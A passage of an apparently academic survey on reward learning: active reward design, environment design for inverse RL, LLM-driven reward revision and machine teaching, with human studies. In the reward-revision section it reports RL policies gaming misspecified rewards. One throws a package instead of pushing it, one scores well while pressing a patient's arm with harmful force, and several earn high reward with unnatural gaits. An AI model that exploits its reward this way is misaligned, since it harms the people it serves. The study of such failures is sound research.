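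Mindermann and colleagues also gave the simulated designers quadratic rewards, with hundreds of terms for combinations of features, but still offered them only linear proxies. For example, Alice might dislike a stop during a night flight more than the sum of her separate penalties for stops and night flights. No linear proxy can express this, but when she chooses between two proxies she is choosing between two flights, each with its own combination of features. Feature queries still led to low regret. A robot that wrongly assumed a linear true reward became confident and performed badly.

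The study tested the method under ideal conditions, because all the designers were simulated and answered large queries as reliably as small ones. As before, the robot cannot learn the lava weight if the training environment has no lava, however many questions it asks.

### Proposing the next environment

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan let the robot choose new environments to try to find the reward's failures during development. Engineers already write a reward, find an environment where it fails, revise it, and repeat, but sometimes they do this after the product is in use.

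He and Dragan describe the process as a decision problem one level above the robot's ordinary task. The state consists of the environments the designer has considered so far and the true reward, which the robot cannot see. Each action adds an environment to that set, and the robot then observes the designer's revised proxy reward. The robot should choose environments that lead to high true reward after deployment, but it doesn't know where it will be deployed, so the method chooses the environment with the largest expected information gain, looking one step ahead.

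Each round goes as follows:

1. The designer writes a proxy, either for all the environments so far or only for the newest one.
2. A particle filter with 500 candidate rewards weights each candidate by the observation model and resamples.
3. The robot draws 64 possible environments at random and plans in each of them for every particle.
4. It estimates the information gain of each environment and shows the designer the best one.

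The third step requires computing 32,000 plans. He and Dragan computed them in batches, which took about four minutes. Computing them one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours at their speed for single plans.

When estimating the gain, the robot should also average over all the proxies a fallible designer might write. To avoid this, He and Dragan assume that her next proxy will equal the true reward, so the robot treats each particle in turn as both. In the lava example, this raises the estimated gain from 0.30 to 0.33 bits for an environment with lava, and from 0.12 to 0.18 bits for another environment with grass. The order stays the same here, but the shortcut makes questions look more useful than they are.

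The posterior is also approximate. When the designer revises one proxy for all environments, the update counts the first environment again in every round, as though each revision were independent evidence. This is likely to make the robot overconfident.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. Simulated designers wrote rewards over six features. Environments with high information gain led to significantly lower regret than random environments or those with the closest obstacles. The robot assumed $\beta = 1$ although the designers' value was at most 0.1, so this result does not depend on knowing how careful the designer is.

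The chosen environments also tended to be ones where the current reward failed, even though the method doesn't select for failures. One was a nearly empty road on which the car crashed into one of the two other cars. This is probably because information gain is high where the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour, so the behaviour the current reward produces there is wrong under at least some of them.

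Fourteen roboticists from He and Dragan's institution then designed rewards for the car over four rounds. There was no known true reward, so He and Dragan counted violations such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the proposed environments caused the fewest violations in new environments. Some of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures involved no violation, for instance when the car narrowly missed another vehicle, so an engineer who searched only for violations would have overlooked them.

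This method can reveal the weight on lava if some available environments contain lava. If the designer adds a new feature partway through, the robot recomputes its posterior from all her earlier proxies with that feature included. But neither helps with something that the simulator lacks and the designer hasn't thought of.

### Choosing where a person demonstrates

The same choice arises when a person demonstrates a task instead of writing a reward. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment $T$ where the robot expects to do worst, given what it believes:

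$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right].$$

$V^*_{R,T}$ is the most reward any policy could earn in $T$ if the true reward were $R$, and $V^\pi_{R,T}$ is what policy $\pi$ would earn. The regret is the difference between them, and the criterion averages it over the posterior. In the running example, the best single policy has an expected regret of 0.47 in the environment with lava and 0.13 in the one with grass, so this criterion also ranks the lava environment higher.

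Regret and information gain can give different results for whether a question is useful. Suppose the robot knows that the lava weight is either −3 or −4, and that every detour takes two extra steps. It should take the detour in both cases, so its expected regret is zero and it has nothing useful to ask. The information gain is still slightly positive, because a person who dislikes lava more would slip less often. Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret because it ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect any decision.

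In a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, their learner chose three layouts, saw two demonstrations in each, and located all the goals and the lava. With a single fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal, and with three random mazes it still didn't find all the goals. For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the posterior with a separate estimate from each environment. The next table gives average performance in unfamiliar environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

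| Learner | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing test situations carefully helped in the maze and in Swimmer. In the other two simulated bodies, randomly varied situations did at least as well, although the margins of error overlap. Learning a reward isn't always worthwhile. In Swimmer, the expert's actions worked almost unchanged in every variation.

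*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) explains when the choice of environment matters by measuring how much each one would reveal about every combination of reward weights, assuming a linear reward and a noisily rational expert. If each action has only one possible outcome, this information is $\beta$ times the covariance of the feature counts across the routes the expert might take. An environment therefore reveals nothing about the weight on lava if every route has the same lava count. The learner first visits all the environments in turn, then chooses the one that would reveal the most about the combination of weights it has learned least about.

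Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the set has an extra error from anything that no available environment reveals, and no order of questions can remove that error.

In their experiments, the learner did better when it skipped the warm-up that the proof requires. With 100 random mazes, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that visited the mazes in turn did after 100. In another test, each method learned from 100 demonstrations across ten environments. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the worst loss in unfamiliar environments was 0.13 for this method, 0.17 for Kleine Buening and colleagues' method and 0.20 for visiting the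 environments in turn. When all ten were about equally different, the worst loss was about 0.03 for all three methods.

The two groups, which share two authors, also disagree about mazes where the person can't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard these mazes as useless, but Villin and colleagues' learner often chose them. Villin and colleagues' expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells within reach are equally good. This inference is only as reliable as the observation model, since a real person who can't reach a goal might stop trying.

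### How engineers and language models revise rewards

Most reward design in 2025 and 2026 does not use a posterior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a common loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward. Language models now often propose and revise the rewards. In one run of the Eureka system, a language model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button, and the resulting policies succeeded between 0 and 89 per cent of the time. Eureka kept the best reward function and gave the model statistics from training with it, so that the model could write an improved version.

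This paper's benchmark reimplements 14 such methods, some of which keep a population or tree of rewards instead of only the best one. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and giving the model a short history of earlier attempts.

Numerical feedback may not show how a robot achieves its score. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot to push a package to a target while staying in contact with it. When trained with a reward from another system, Eureka, the robot threw the package. Their own system, RDA, uses a model that can interpret images. It splits the instruction into subtasks and scores each one from videos of the trained robot. When the videos showed the robot pushing with its torso, RDA changed the reward so that forward motion counted only while both hands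 touched the package.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but RDA's task success rate was slightly lower, at 0.42. The instruction scores came from a language model related to the one RDA uses, so it may miss the same errors. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found RDA less consistent on humanoid and care tasks, possibly because images don't show everything that matters, such as contact force. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one of the benchmark's policies scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

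Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still involve a person but ask her for preferences instead of rewards. She first lists what matters and how to measure it. The method then tracks the region of weights consistent with all her answers. At each step it finds a centre of the region and constructs two trajectories that would be equally good under the central weights, so that either answer rules out a large part of the region. For example, if the central weights make one lava cell as bad as two steps, the question could be whether she would rather walk six steps or walk four and cross a lava cell. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights, and each tenfold increase in precision adds about the same number of questions.

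The trajectories are hypothetical, so this method can include lava in a question without an environment that contains any, provided lava is on the list. Its weakness is that it treats every answer as certain. Someone who answers 5 per cent of questions wrongly has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20, and one mistake permanently rules out the true weights. Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never conflict, because each question divides the region that remains. This also means that no contradiction will reveal a mistake.

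### What the robot still knows about its uncertainty

These methods leave the robot with very different records of what it has not learned.

| Method | What remains after the last answer |
|---|---|
| Active inverse reward design | Probabilities for all candidate rewards |
| Assisted reward design | A sample of candidate rewards from the posterior |
| Environment design for IRL, small problems | A sample of candidate rewards from the posterior |
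| Environment design for IRL, large problems | One reward fitted to all demonstrations |
| Villin and colleagues | One estimate, with bounds on its error |
| Shi and Knox | A region of possible weights, without probabilities |
| Eureka and RDA | The reward whose policy scored best |

Mindermann and colleagues, like He and Dragan, tested the average reward from the posterior, so their robots used uncertainty to choose questions but not to act cautiously afterwards. A risk-averse planner could use the same posterior to act cautiously.

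Eureka and RDA treat the best reward so far as the one to optimise and revise. Even with a population of rewards, they use its members as starting points for further search and don't assign each a probability of being what the designer wants. Yet these systems already collect the kind of evidence that active inverse reward design uses. When a judge ranks eight policies trained on eight rewards, it has in effect answered a discrete query about behaviour in the training environment. A system could use that ranking to update a posterior over rewards, with little computation beyond the training it has already done.

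The posterior would describe what the judge rewards, which may not be what the designer wants. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched videos of the trained policies and rated how well each completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple arm movements but only 0.26 for humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural.

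## Which examples best reveal a robot's reward to an ideal learner?

A robot that teaches already knows its own reward, so it can choose examples to fit that reward, while a robot that asks questions has to allow for every answer it might get. By repeated halving, a learner needed five environments to narrow the penalty for crossing a lava cell from between 0 and 32 extra steps to a range of one step. A robot that knows the penalty is 10.5 steps can teach the learner that it lies between 10 and 11 with two environments. In one, the robot takes a detour of 10 extra steps to avoid the lava, and in the other, it crosses the lava to avoid a detour of 11.

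### The teaching objective

*Algorithmic teaching* means choosing examples by means of a model of how the learner will update on them. Huang and colleagues look for the $n$ environments that maximise the learner's final probability of the true weights:

$$\arg\max_{E_1,\dots,E_n} P(w^*\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n), \qquad P(w\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i\mid w,E_i).$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the robot's optimal trajectory in environment $E_i$. The robot always behaves optimally, so it can influence the learner only through its choice of environments. Changing the starting state is often enough.

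The best examples depend on the learner's observation model. An ideal learner knows that the robot is optimal. It gives a trajectory probability 1 under a candidate reward if no other trajectory would earn more, and probability 0 otherwise. Each example therefore eliminates the candidates under which it is not optimal and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If all candidates were equally probable at the start and $m$ wrong ones remain, the learner's probability of the true reward is $1/(m+1)$.

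### How one choice cuts the weight space

Suppose the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ when it could have taken $b$. With a linear reward, the ideal learner concludes that

$$w^\top\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,b)\big)\ge 0,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected feature counts if the robot takes $a$ in $s$ and behaves optimally afterwards. The boundary of this region passes through zero, so the inequality rules out half of all weight vectors. Each alternative action gives another such *half-space*, and the true weights lie where all the half-spaces overlap.

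*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) uses the example of a six-cell grid with two features, white and grey. The robot can start in any cell except the goal.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Goal (white) | Grey | White |
| Bottom | White | White | White |

The robot dislikes grey so much that from the top right corner it walks around the bottom row, which takes four moves instead of two. With a discount factor of 0.9, and after cancelling the terms that both routes share, this choice implies

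$$w_{\text{grey}} \le (1+0.9^2+0.9^3)\,w_{\text{white}} = 2.539\,w_{\text{white}}.$$

The next table shows how much the learner finds out from three possible starts. Weights that differ only in scale count as the same direction.

| Start | Constraints on the weights | Directions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | $w_{\text{white}}\le 0$ | 50% |
| Bottom middle | $w_{\text{white}}\le 0$ and $w_{\text{grey}}\le w_{\text{white}}$ | 12.5% |
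| Top right | $w_{\text{white}}\le 0$ and $w_{\text{grey}}\le 2.539\,w_{\text{white}}$ | 6.0% |

On a plot with the white weight on the horizontal axis and the grey weight on the vertical axis, a walk from the bottom left leaves the whole left half possible. A walk from the bottom middle narrows the possible weights to a 45-degree wedge, and one from the top right narrows them to a 21.5-degree wedge.

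No further example in this grid can narrow that last wedge, which is the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*, the set of all weights under which the policy is optimal. A learner that acts on weights from inside the wedge will lose nothing. Brown and Niekum say this is true of all weights in the class except a constant reward, but it can fail on the edge of the wedge. If white cells are worth exactly 0 and grey cells −1, the robot's policy is optimal, but so is wandering over the white cells forever.

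### Choosing examples by volume

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) gave the first algorithm for choosing such demonstrations. It draws many weight vectors at random from a cube and counts how many satisfy all the constraints so far. For each possible starting state, it works out how much a robot demonstration from there would lower the count. It adds the demonstration that lowers the count most, then repeats.

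The algorithm was tested on four navigation tasks. In one, the reward penalizes dark ground much more than light ground, and the algorithm chose a single demonstration that starts where a short dark route and a long light route are almost equally good. The robot's choice of the light route therefore reveals how large the penalty for dark ground is relative to that for light ground. To reach similar performance, a learner shown demonstrations from random starts needed about 16 times as many in the two tasks with one goal, and 8 times as many in the two with two goals.

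People don't usually find these starting points by themselves. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people online to choose the most informative paths for teaching a robot. People chose where each path started, and the path then followed the optimal route. Only 5 of the 40 people who got no further advice chose an optimal set. The other 40 were told that a path is more informative when the alternatives around its start are also good, and 17 of them did. Each task had ten people per group, and the advice significantly reduced the robot's remaining uncertainty only in the task that penalized dark ground.

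### Why choosing one example at a time works

Both this algorithm and the one Huang and colleagues use choose their examples greedily. This works well for an ideal learner because another example can never bring back an eliminated candidate, and because an example rules out the same candidates whenever the learner sees it. An example therefore can't eliminate more of the remaining candidates late in the sequence than it would have early on. A function with this property of diminishing returns is called *submodular*.

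Suppose the best set of $n$ examples would eliminate $K$ wrong candidates. At any stage, at least one example in that set must close $1/n$ of the gap between the number eliminated so far and $K$, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $n$ choices, the remaining gap is at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n K < \frac{K}{e},$$

so the greedy algorithm eliminates at least $1-1/e$, or 63 per cent, as many candidates as the best set. Cakmak and Lopes state the same bound for volume. They print it with an uncertainty measure that is always negative, which would make the greedy set better than the best possible one, but the bound is correct for the volume removed.

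The guarantee applies to the number of candidates eliminated and doesn't carry over to the learner's probability of the true reward. Suppose there are twelve wrong candidates. Environments A and B eliminate six each, with no overlap, while C eliminates four of A's and three of B's. The greedy algorithm picks C and then B, which together eliminate ten candidates, or 83 per cent of what A and B would eliminate. But the learner's probability of the true reward is then only 1/3, whereas A and B would have raised it to 1. Adding A as a third example would also raise it to 1. The argument also fails for learners that lower a candidate's probability without eliminating it.

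### Covering the constraints instead

Brown and Niekum found several problems with using volume. A small volume doesn't guarantee good behaviour, so somebody has to tune the stopping threshold for each task. With many features, the remaining region can be so small that random sampling misses it. The method also fails when the robot demonstrates two equally good actions. The two inequalities then combine into an equation, and the remaining weights lie on a flat surface with zero volume. The algorithm stops as if the learner knew everything, even if it has no information about most of the features.

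Their own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for demonstrations that together imply every constraint in the behavioural equivalence class:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights, and the expected feature counts $\mu(s,a)$ for every state and action.
2. List all the half-spaces that define the behavioural equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant ones. To test a constraint, drop it and use linear programming to check whether weights that satisfy the others could violate it. If they couldn't, it is redundant.
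4. Generate candidate demonstrations from every starting state, and record which of the remaining constraints each one implies.
5. Repeatedly add the demonstration that covers the most uncovered constraints, until none are left.

In the six-cell grid, $w_{\text{grey}}\le w_{\text{white}}$ is redundant because it follows from the other two constraints. The walk from the top right covers both, so the algorithm stops after one demonstration. It needs to solve only one planning problem because the robot's optimal policy stays the same.

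The greedy step's $(1-1/e)$ guarantee, about 63 per cent, applies to the share of constraints covered by a fixed number of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum describe it as an approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, which can't be right because no method can use fewer than the minimum. For covering all the constraints, the argument above gives a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so with 20 constraints the algorithm might need about three times the minimum. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) reaches a similar result for a learner that copies actions without inferring a reward. Finding the smallest teaching set for that learner is NP-hard, but the paper's efficient algorithm comes within a factor that is logarithmic in the number of actions.

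Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state. A learner then inferred a reward from the chosen demonstrations and planned with it.

| Method | Demonstrations | States with a wrong action | Reward lost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
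| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 |
| Set cover, redundant constraints kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |

The volume method did much worse than random choice, probably because it stopped too early. Random choice did fairly well because most of the wrong actions it led to lost very little reward. The benefit of careful teaching therefore depends on how much the rare mistakes matter.

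Set cover also gives a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions, because a teacher who knows the reward should need fewer examples. In 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum found that asking about the state with the most uncertain action ended up no better than asking at random, but asking where the learner risked the largest loss came close to the benchmark.

A learner can also benefit from knowing that it is being taught. Brown and Niekum multiply the usual likelihood by $\exp(-\lambda\, g)$, where $g$ is how much less informative the demonstrations are under a candidate reward than the best set of the same size. If a candidate reward would have led a good teacher to start somewhere else, its probability falls. A listener reasons the same way when inferring "not all" from "some". In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary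 Bayesian IRL. However, it would draw false conclusions from someone who was just doing the task.

### Teaching across environments

A behavioural equivalence class is specific to one environment, so a learner taught perfectly in the park with the short detour could still be wrong about the park with the long detour. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends set cover to a collection of environments. Its algorithm picks environments greedily until they can together supply every constraint available in the collection, then picks examples within them.

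The teacher can also use comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. In a small grid with a budget of five examples, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights the most, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited examples, comparisons narrowed them the most, because they can rank two bad trajectories, which a demonstration of the best one can't do.

Larian and colleagues generated 50 grids with the same reward, held out ten for testing, and repeated the experiment ten times. Learners taught by their algorithm had zero regret in the held-out grids with every type of feedback, and close to zero in a second set of environments with lava. Learners given the same number of randomly chosen examples had substantially more regret in the held-out grids. The algorithm used an average of 4 to 12 environments, depending on the type of feedback. Random teaching used slightly more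 environments in every case but covered only a small fraction of the constraints, so it did worse because of the examples it chose, not because they lacked variety. The teacher in these tests never made a mistake, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

### What the ideal learner has to be able to do

An ideal learner forgets nothing, since it keeps every constraint it has ever inferred. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study one that remembers only its current weights. After each demonstration it adjusts them:

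$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\big(\phi(\xi_t)-\phi_t\big).$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the vector of feature counts that the learner's own policy would produce from the same start, and $\eta$ is the step size. Repeating an example can now be useful, and a later example can undo an earlier one. The teacher watches the learner and picks the demonstration that moves the learner's weights closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, as long as some demonstration always pushes the weights in nearly the right direction. In a driving simulator, a teacher with only a noisy estimate of the learner's policy did almost as well as one that knew everything about it.

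The ideal learner also has to know the features. If it doesn't, an optimal demonstration may not be the best one to show. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal robot goes right and alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step. The learner could match everything it sees by going left instead, averaging −0.75. If the robot demonstrated a worse policy, alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner's worst possible average would be −0.25.

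Haug and colleagues measure this danger with the *teaching risk*. In the simplest case, where the learner lacks some of the features, this is the length of the missing part of the true weight vector, after scaling the whole vector to length 1. Suppose the weights are −1 for steps, −2 for grass and −3 for lava. The teaching risk is 0.80 for a learner that can't see lava, 0.53 for one that can't see grass, and 0.27 for one that can't count steps. If the learner matches the teacher's behaviour in the features it sees, the difference in their true reward is at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature counts. Haug and colleagues propose that, before giving more demonstrations, the teacher give the learner access to whichever feature reduces the risk most, for example by explaining it or adding a sensor.

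Finally, an ideal learner can tell the best trajectory from one that is only slightly worse. The most efficient examples rely heavily on this because they are close decisions. In the two lava environments at the start of this section, the robot's choice is better than the alternative by only half a step. An ideal learner becomes certain that the lava is as bad as 10 to 11 extra steps. A learner that started with the same range but assumed a noisily rational robot with $\beta=1$ would give that conclusion a probability of only about 24 per cent.

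## How do people infer a robot's objective from what it does?

A passenger in a robot car sees only roughly where the car goes and how fast, and she cannot add up its reward in her head. Huang and colleagues therefore modelled several kinds of imperfect observer, chose examples to suit each one, and tested the examples on people.

### Models of an imperfect observer

An exact learner discards every candidate reward under which the robot's trajectory was not optimal. Huang and colleagues relax this rule in two ways. Let $d$ be the distance between the trajectory the robot took and the best trajectory under candidate $w$. An observer who *eliminates* candidates discards $w$ only if $d$ is larger than a tolerance $\tau$. An observer who *reweights* them keeps every candidate but multiplies its probability by $e^{-\lambda d}$, which shrinks as $d$ grows.

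They combine each rule with three measures of distance:

- *Reward distance* is the reward that the robot's trajectory loses, under $w$, compared with the best one. It suits an observer who has trouble comparing totals that are nearly equal.
- *Euclidean distance* is the average gap between the two trajectories at the same moment. It suits an observer who confuses trajectories that look alike.
- *Strategy distance* is zero if both trajectories are of the same type, such as merging in front of another car, and infinite otherwise.

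With strategy distance, elimination and reweighting give the same result, so there are five different models instead of six.

Suppose a robot walks 10 extra steps to avoid a cell of lava, and its detour averages 5 cells from the direct route. The table compares three possible lava penalties, measured in steps.

| Penalty | Best route under this penalty | Reward distance | Euclidean distance | Strategy |
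|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cross the lava | 6 | 5 | Different |
| 9.5 | Cross the lava | 0.5 | 5 | Different |
| 14 | Detour | 0 | 0 | Same |

An exact learner eliminates the first two candidates. An observer who eliminates by reward distance, with a tolerance of 1, keeps the penalty of 9.5. If she instead reweights with $\lambda = 1$, she multiplies the probability of 9.5 by 0.61 and the probability of 4 by 0.002. An observer who uses Euclidean distance treats 4 and 9.5 alike, because both would have sent the robot along the same route.

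Reweighting by reward distance is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. For a given candidate, the best possible reward is a constant, so subtracting it scales every trajectory's score by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. The parameter $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$. In maximum-entropy IRL the noise comes from a demonstrator who makes mistakes, whereas here the robot acts optimally and the noise is in the observer's judgement. Huang and colleagues left out the normalisation in their experiments because it changed little, so their version is strictly an approximation that replaces the normalising constant with the best trajectory's score.

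### The driving study

The robot in the study is a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other car. Its goal is either to merge into the right lane or to drive forward. Varying the goal and the other car's position and speed gives 21,216 environments. In most of them, the two cars don't need to interact. The remaining environments fall into three classes, and the robot car has two strategies in each.

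| Class | Situation | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | The other car is in the lane the robot must enter | Speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | The other car is in front | Stay behind, or change lanes to pass |
| Tailgating | The other car is close behind | Change lanes, or speed up |

For each observer model, a greedy algorithm picked up to ten environments that would raise that observer's probability of the true reward. It picked only one for the exact learner, because in that environment the best trajectory under every wrong candidate differed at least slightly from the car's. Huang and colleagues reasoned that people need several examples to learn, so they set $\tau$ and $\lambda$ to the powers of ten that made the algorithm show the most distinct examples, rather than fitting them to human judgements.

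Of 191 people recruited online, 30 were excluded because they could not name the car's two possible goals, which left 161. Each participant watched the examples chosen for one of six models (the five approximate ones and exact inference). In each of six new environments, they then picked the car's trajectory from four options, two for each strategy, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score was the confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

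Examples chosen for an observer who eliminates candidates by Euclidean distance gave the best scores, significantly better than the exact learner's single example ($p = 0.025$). Huang and colleagues picked this model as the best of five after seeing the scores, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The type of distance had a marginal effect ($p = 0.07$), and it made no difference whether the model eliminated or reweighted candidates.

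The better scores did not come from showing more examples. The number of examples was almost uncorrelated with performance ($r = 0.03$).

People can also learn from examples they see during a robot's normal operation, so Huang and colleagues showed another 28 people (after exclusions) the car in eight random environments. To avoid an unusually informative or uninformative set, they generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one with median informativeness for an exact learner. Examples chosen using the best approximate model scored higher than these random ones, but not significantly ($p = 0.23$). The example chosen for the exact learner seemed to do worse than the random ones.

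### Seeing one strategy but not the other

Participants did well on a test if they had seen the correct strategy for it. If they had seen only the other strategy in that class, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For each test, Huang and colleagues' measure counts the examples of the correct strategy or, if there were none, subtracts one for each example of the opposite strategy. The measure correlated strongly with average scores ($r = 0.83$). They devised it after noticing the pattern, and correlations are usually higher between group averages than between individuals, so 0.83 probably overstates how well the measure predicts what one person will learn.

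Suppose someone has watched the car merge ahead and concludes that it always does. In a test where the car merges behind, she considers only two options, both wrong, and with a confidence of 6 she scores −6. Someone who has never seen the car merge has to guess and is right a quarter of the time, so with a confidence of 2 she scores −1 on average.

Even an ideal learner can have this problem. Suppose the robot's lava penalty is 10.5 steps, and the learner thinks any penalty from 0 to 32 is equally likely. When the detour takes 20 extra steps, the robot will cross the lava, and the learner gives this a probability of 0.63. The learner then sees the robot take a 10-step detour. This example is accurate, but it rules out only low penalties, those below 10, so the probability the learner gives to the correct answer falls to 0.45. If the learner also sees the robot cross the lava to avoid an 11-step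 detour, which rules out penalties above 11, the probability rises to 1.

In the driving study, an exact learner could avoid this problem by inferring the trade-off from the precise path and speed of a single merge. People seem to notice which manoeuvre the car chose but miss much of the detail. Huang and colleagues suggest that a person may first predict the car's strategy, which requires having seen an example of each strategy, and only then predict its trajectory.

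They therefore added a *coverage* term to the teaching objective. Once no further example would much increase the probability the observer assigns to the true reward, the algorithm adds examples of strategies it has not yet shown. In a follow-up with 53 people (63 before exclusions), one group saw examples from the best approximate model with coverage added. The other group saw one random environment for each of the eight strategies. Two of those strategies were for environments in which the cars do not interact.

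The model with coverage did significantly better than the original random examples ($p = 0.049$), but random examples with coverage did not ($p = 0.159$). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the first result is not corrected for multiple comparisons, and it would not be significant after correcting for even two. The two p-values also don't show whether the model adds anything to coverage, which would require comparing the two coverage groups directly. The overall effect of coverage was marginal, with a reported $p$ of 0.07. The printed statistic, $F(1,107) = 1.82$, would give $p = 0.18$, but 1.82 would match the reported p-value if it were a $t$ value.

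### Copying behaviour or inferring a reward

An observer who copies what she has seen would also need an example of every strategy. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) asked when people infer an agent's reward and when they imitate. An imitator expects the agent to act as it did in the most similar situation she has seen, without inferring its reward.

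For imitators, an algorithm picked the states whose actions best predicted the actions elsewhere. For learners who infer rewards, the set cover method picked trajectories. In simulations, both kinds of learner generally predicted best from the examples chosen for them.

The researchers then showed 147 people one of the two sets and asked them to predict nine further actions. Some participants watched an agent move around a grid of coloured squares, while others watched it treat a simulated HIV patient by switching two drugs on or off. Bar charts showed six of the patient's measurements under disguised names. Afterwards, everyone described how they had made their predictions.

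| Task | Described copying | Described a reward | Accuracy with examples for imitators | Accuracy with examples for reward inference | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 78% | 1 person | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Grid | 15% | 27% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the medical task, most people copied the examples, and they predicted significantly better when the examples were chosen for imitators. Lage and colleagues had expected reward inference to be harder in this task because people would struggle to understand how the drugs affect the measurements. A person has to plan with a reward to predict behaviour from it, which requires knowing what the actions do.

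In the grid, the choice of examples made no difference, but accuracy varied with how people described their reasoning. The 20 participants who described inferring a reward predicted 66 per cent of the actions correctly, while the 11 who described copying predicted 27 per cent. This doesn't prove that thinking about rewards caused the better predictions, since people who understood the task may also have been better at describing it. Many descriptions were too vague to classify.

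Some participants also used the wrong features. A few thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though they had learned from the instructions that it responds only to colour. The simulated learner that inferred rewards from matching examples predicted every test action in the grid correctly, so these examples contained far more information than people took from them.

### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

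What an observer learns from a demonstration depends on what else she thought the robot might have done. The set cover method compares the robot's trajectory with alternatives that differ in one action. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people don't go through these alternatives one by one, and that many of the alternatives make no sense. For example, changing one action might make a delivery robot avoid some mud and then walk through it later, which would not be optimal under any reward in their task.

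A robot can choose demonstrations based on what the person is likely to expect. Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. If it takes a detour that adds two steps, the viewer learns that the penalty for mud is at least 2. She may now expect it to avoid the mud even when the detour adds four steps. A second demonstration, in which the robot crosses the mud in that case, corrects her expectation and shows that the penalty is at most 4.

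The method chooses each demonstration as follows:

1. Start with a model of the rewards the person might have in mind, and draw some samples from it.
2. For every possible demonstration, work out what a person with each sampled reward would expect the robot to do.
3. Compare the robot's trajectory with each expectation. As in set cover, each comparison rules out the rewards under which the alternative would have been better.
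4. Show the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining rewards, then update the model of the person and repeat.

The study's second idea was to introduce the features in stages. The robot first shows how it trades off mud against steps, then battery recharging against steps, and finally all three together. The same three researchers had tried a different way of building up difficulty in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but it did not produce significant learning gains.

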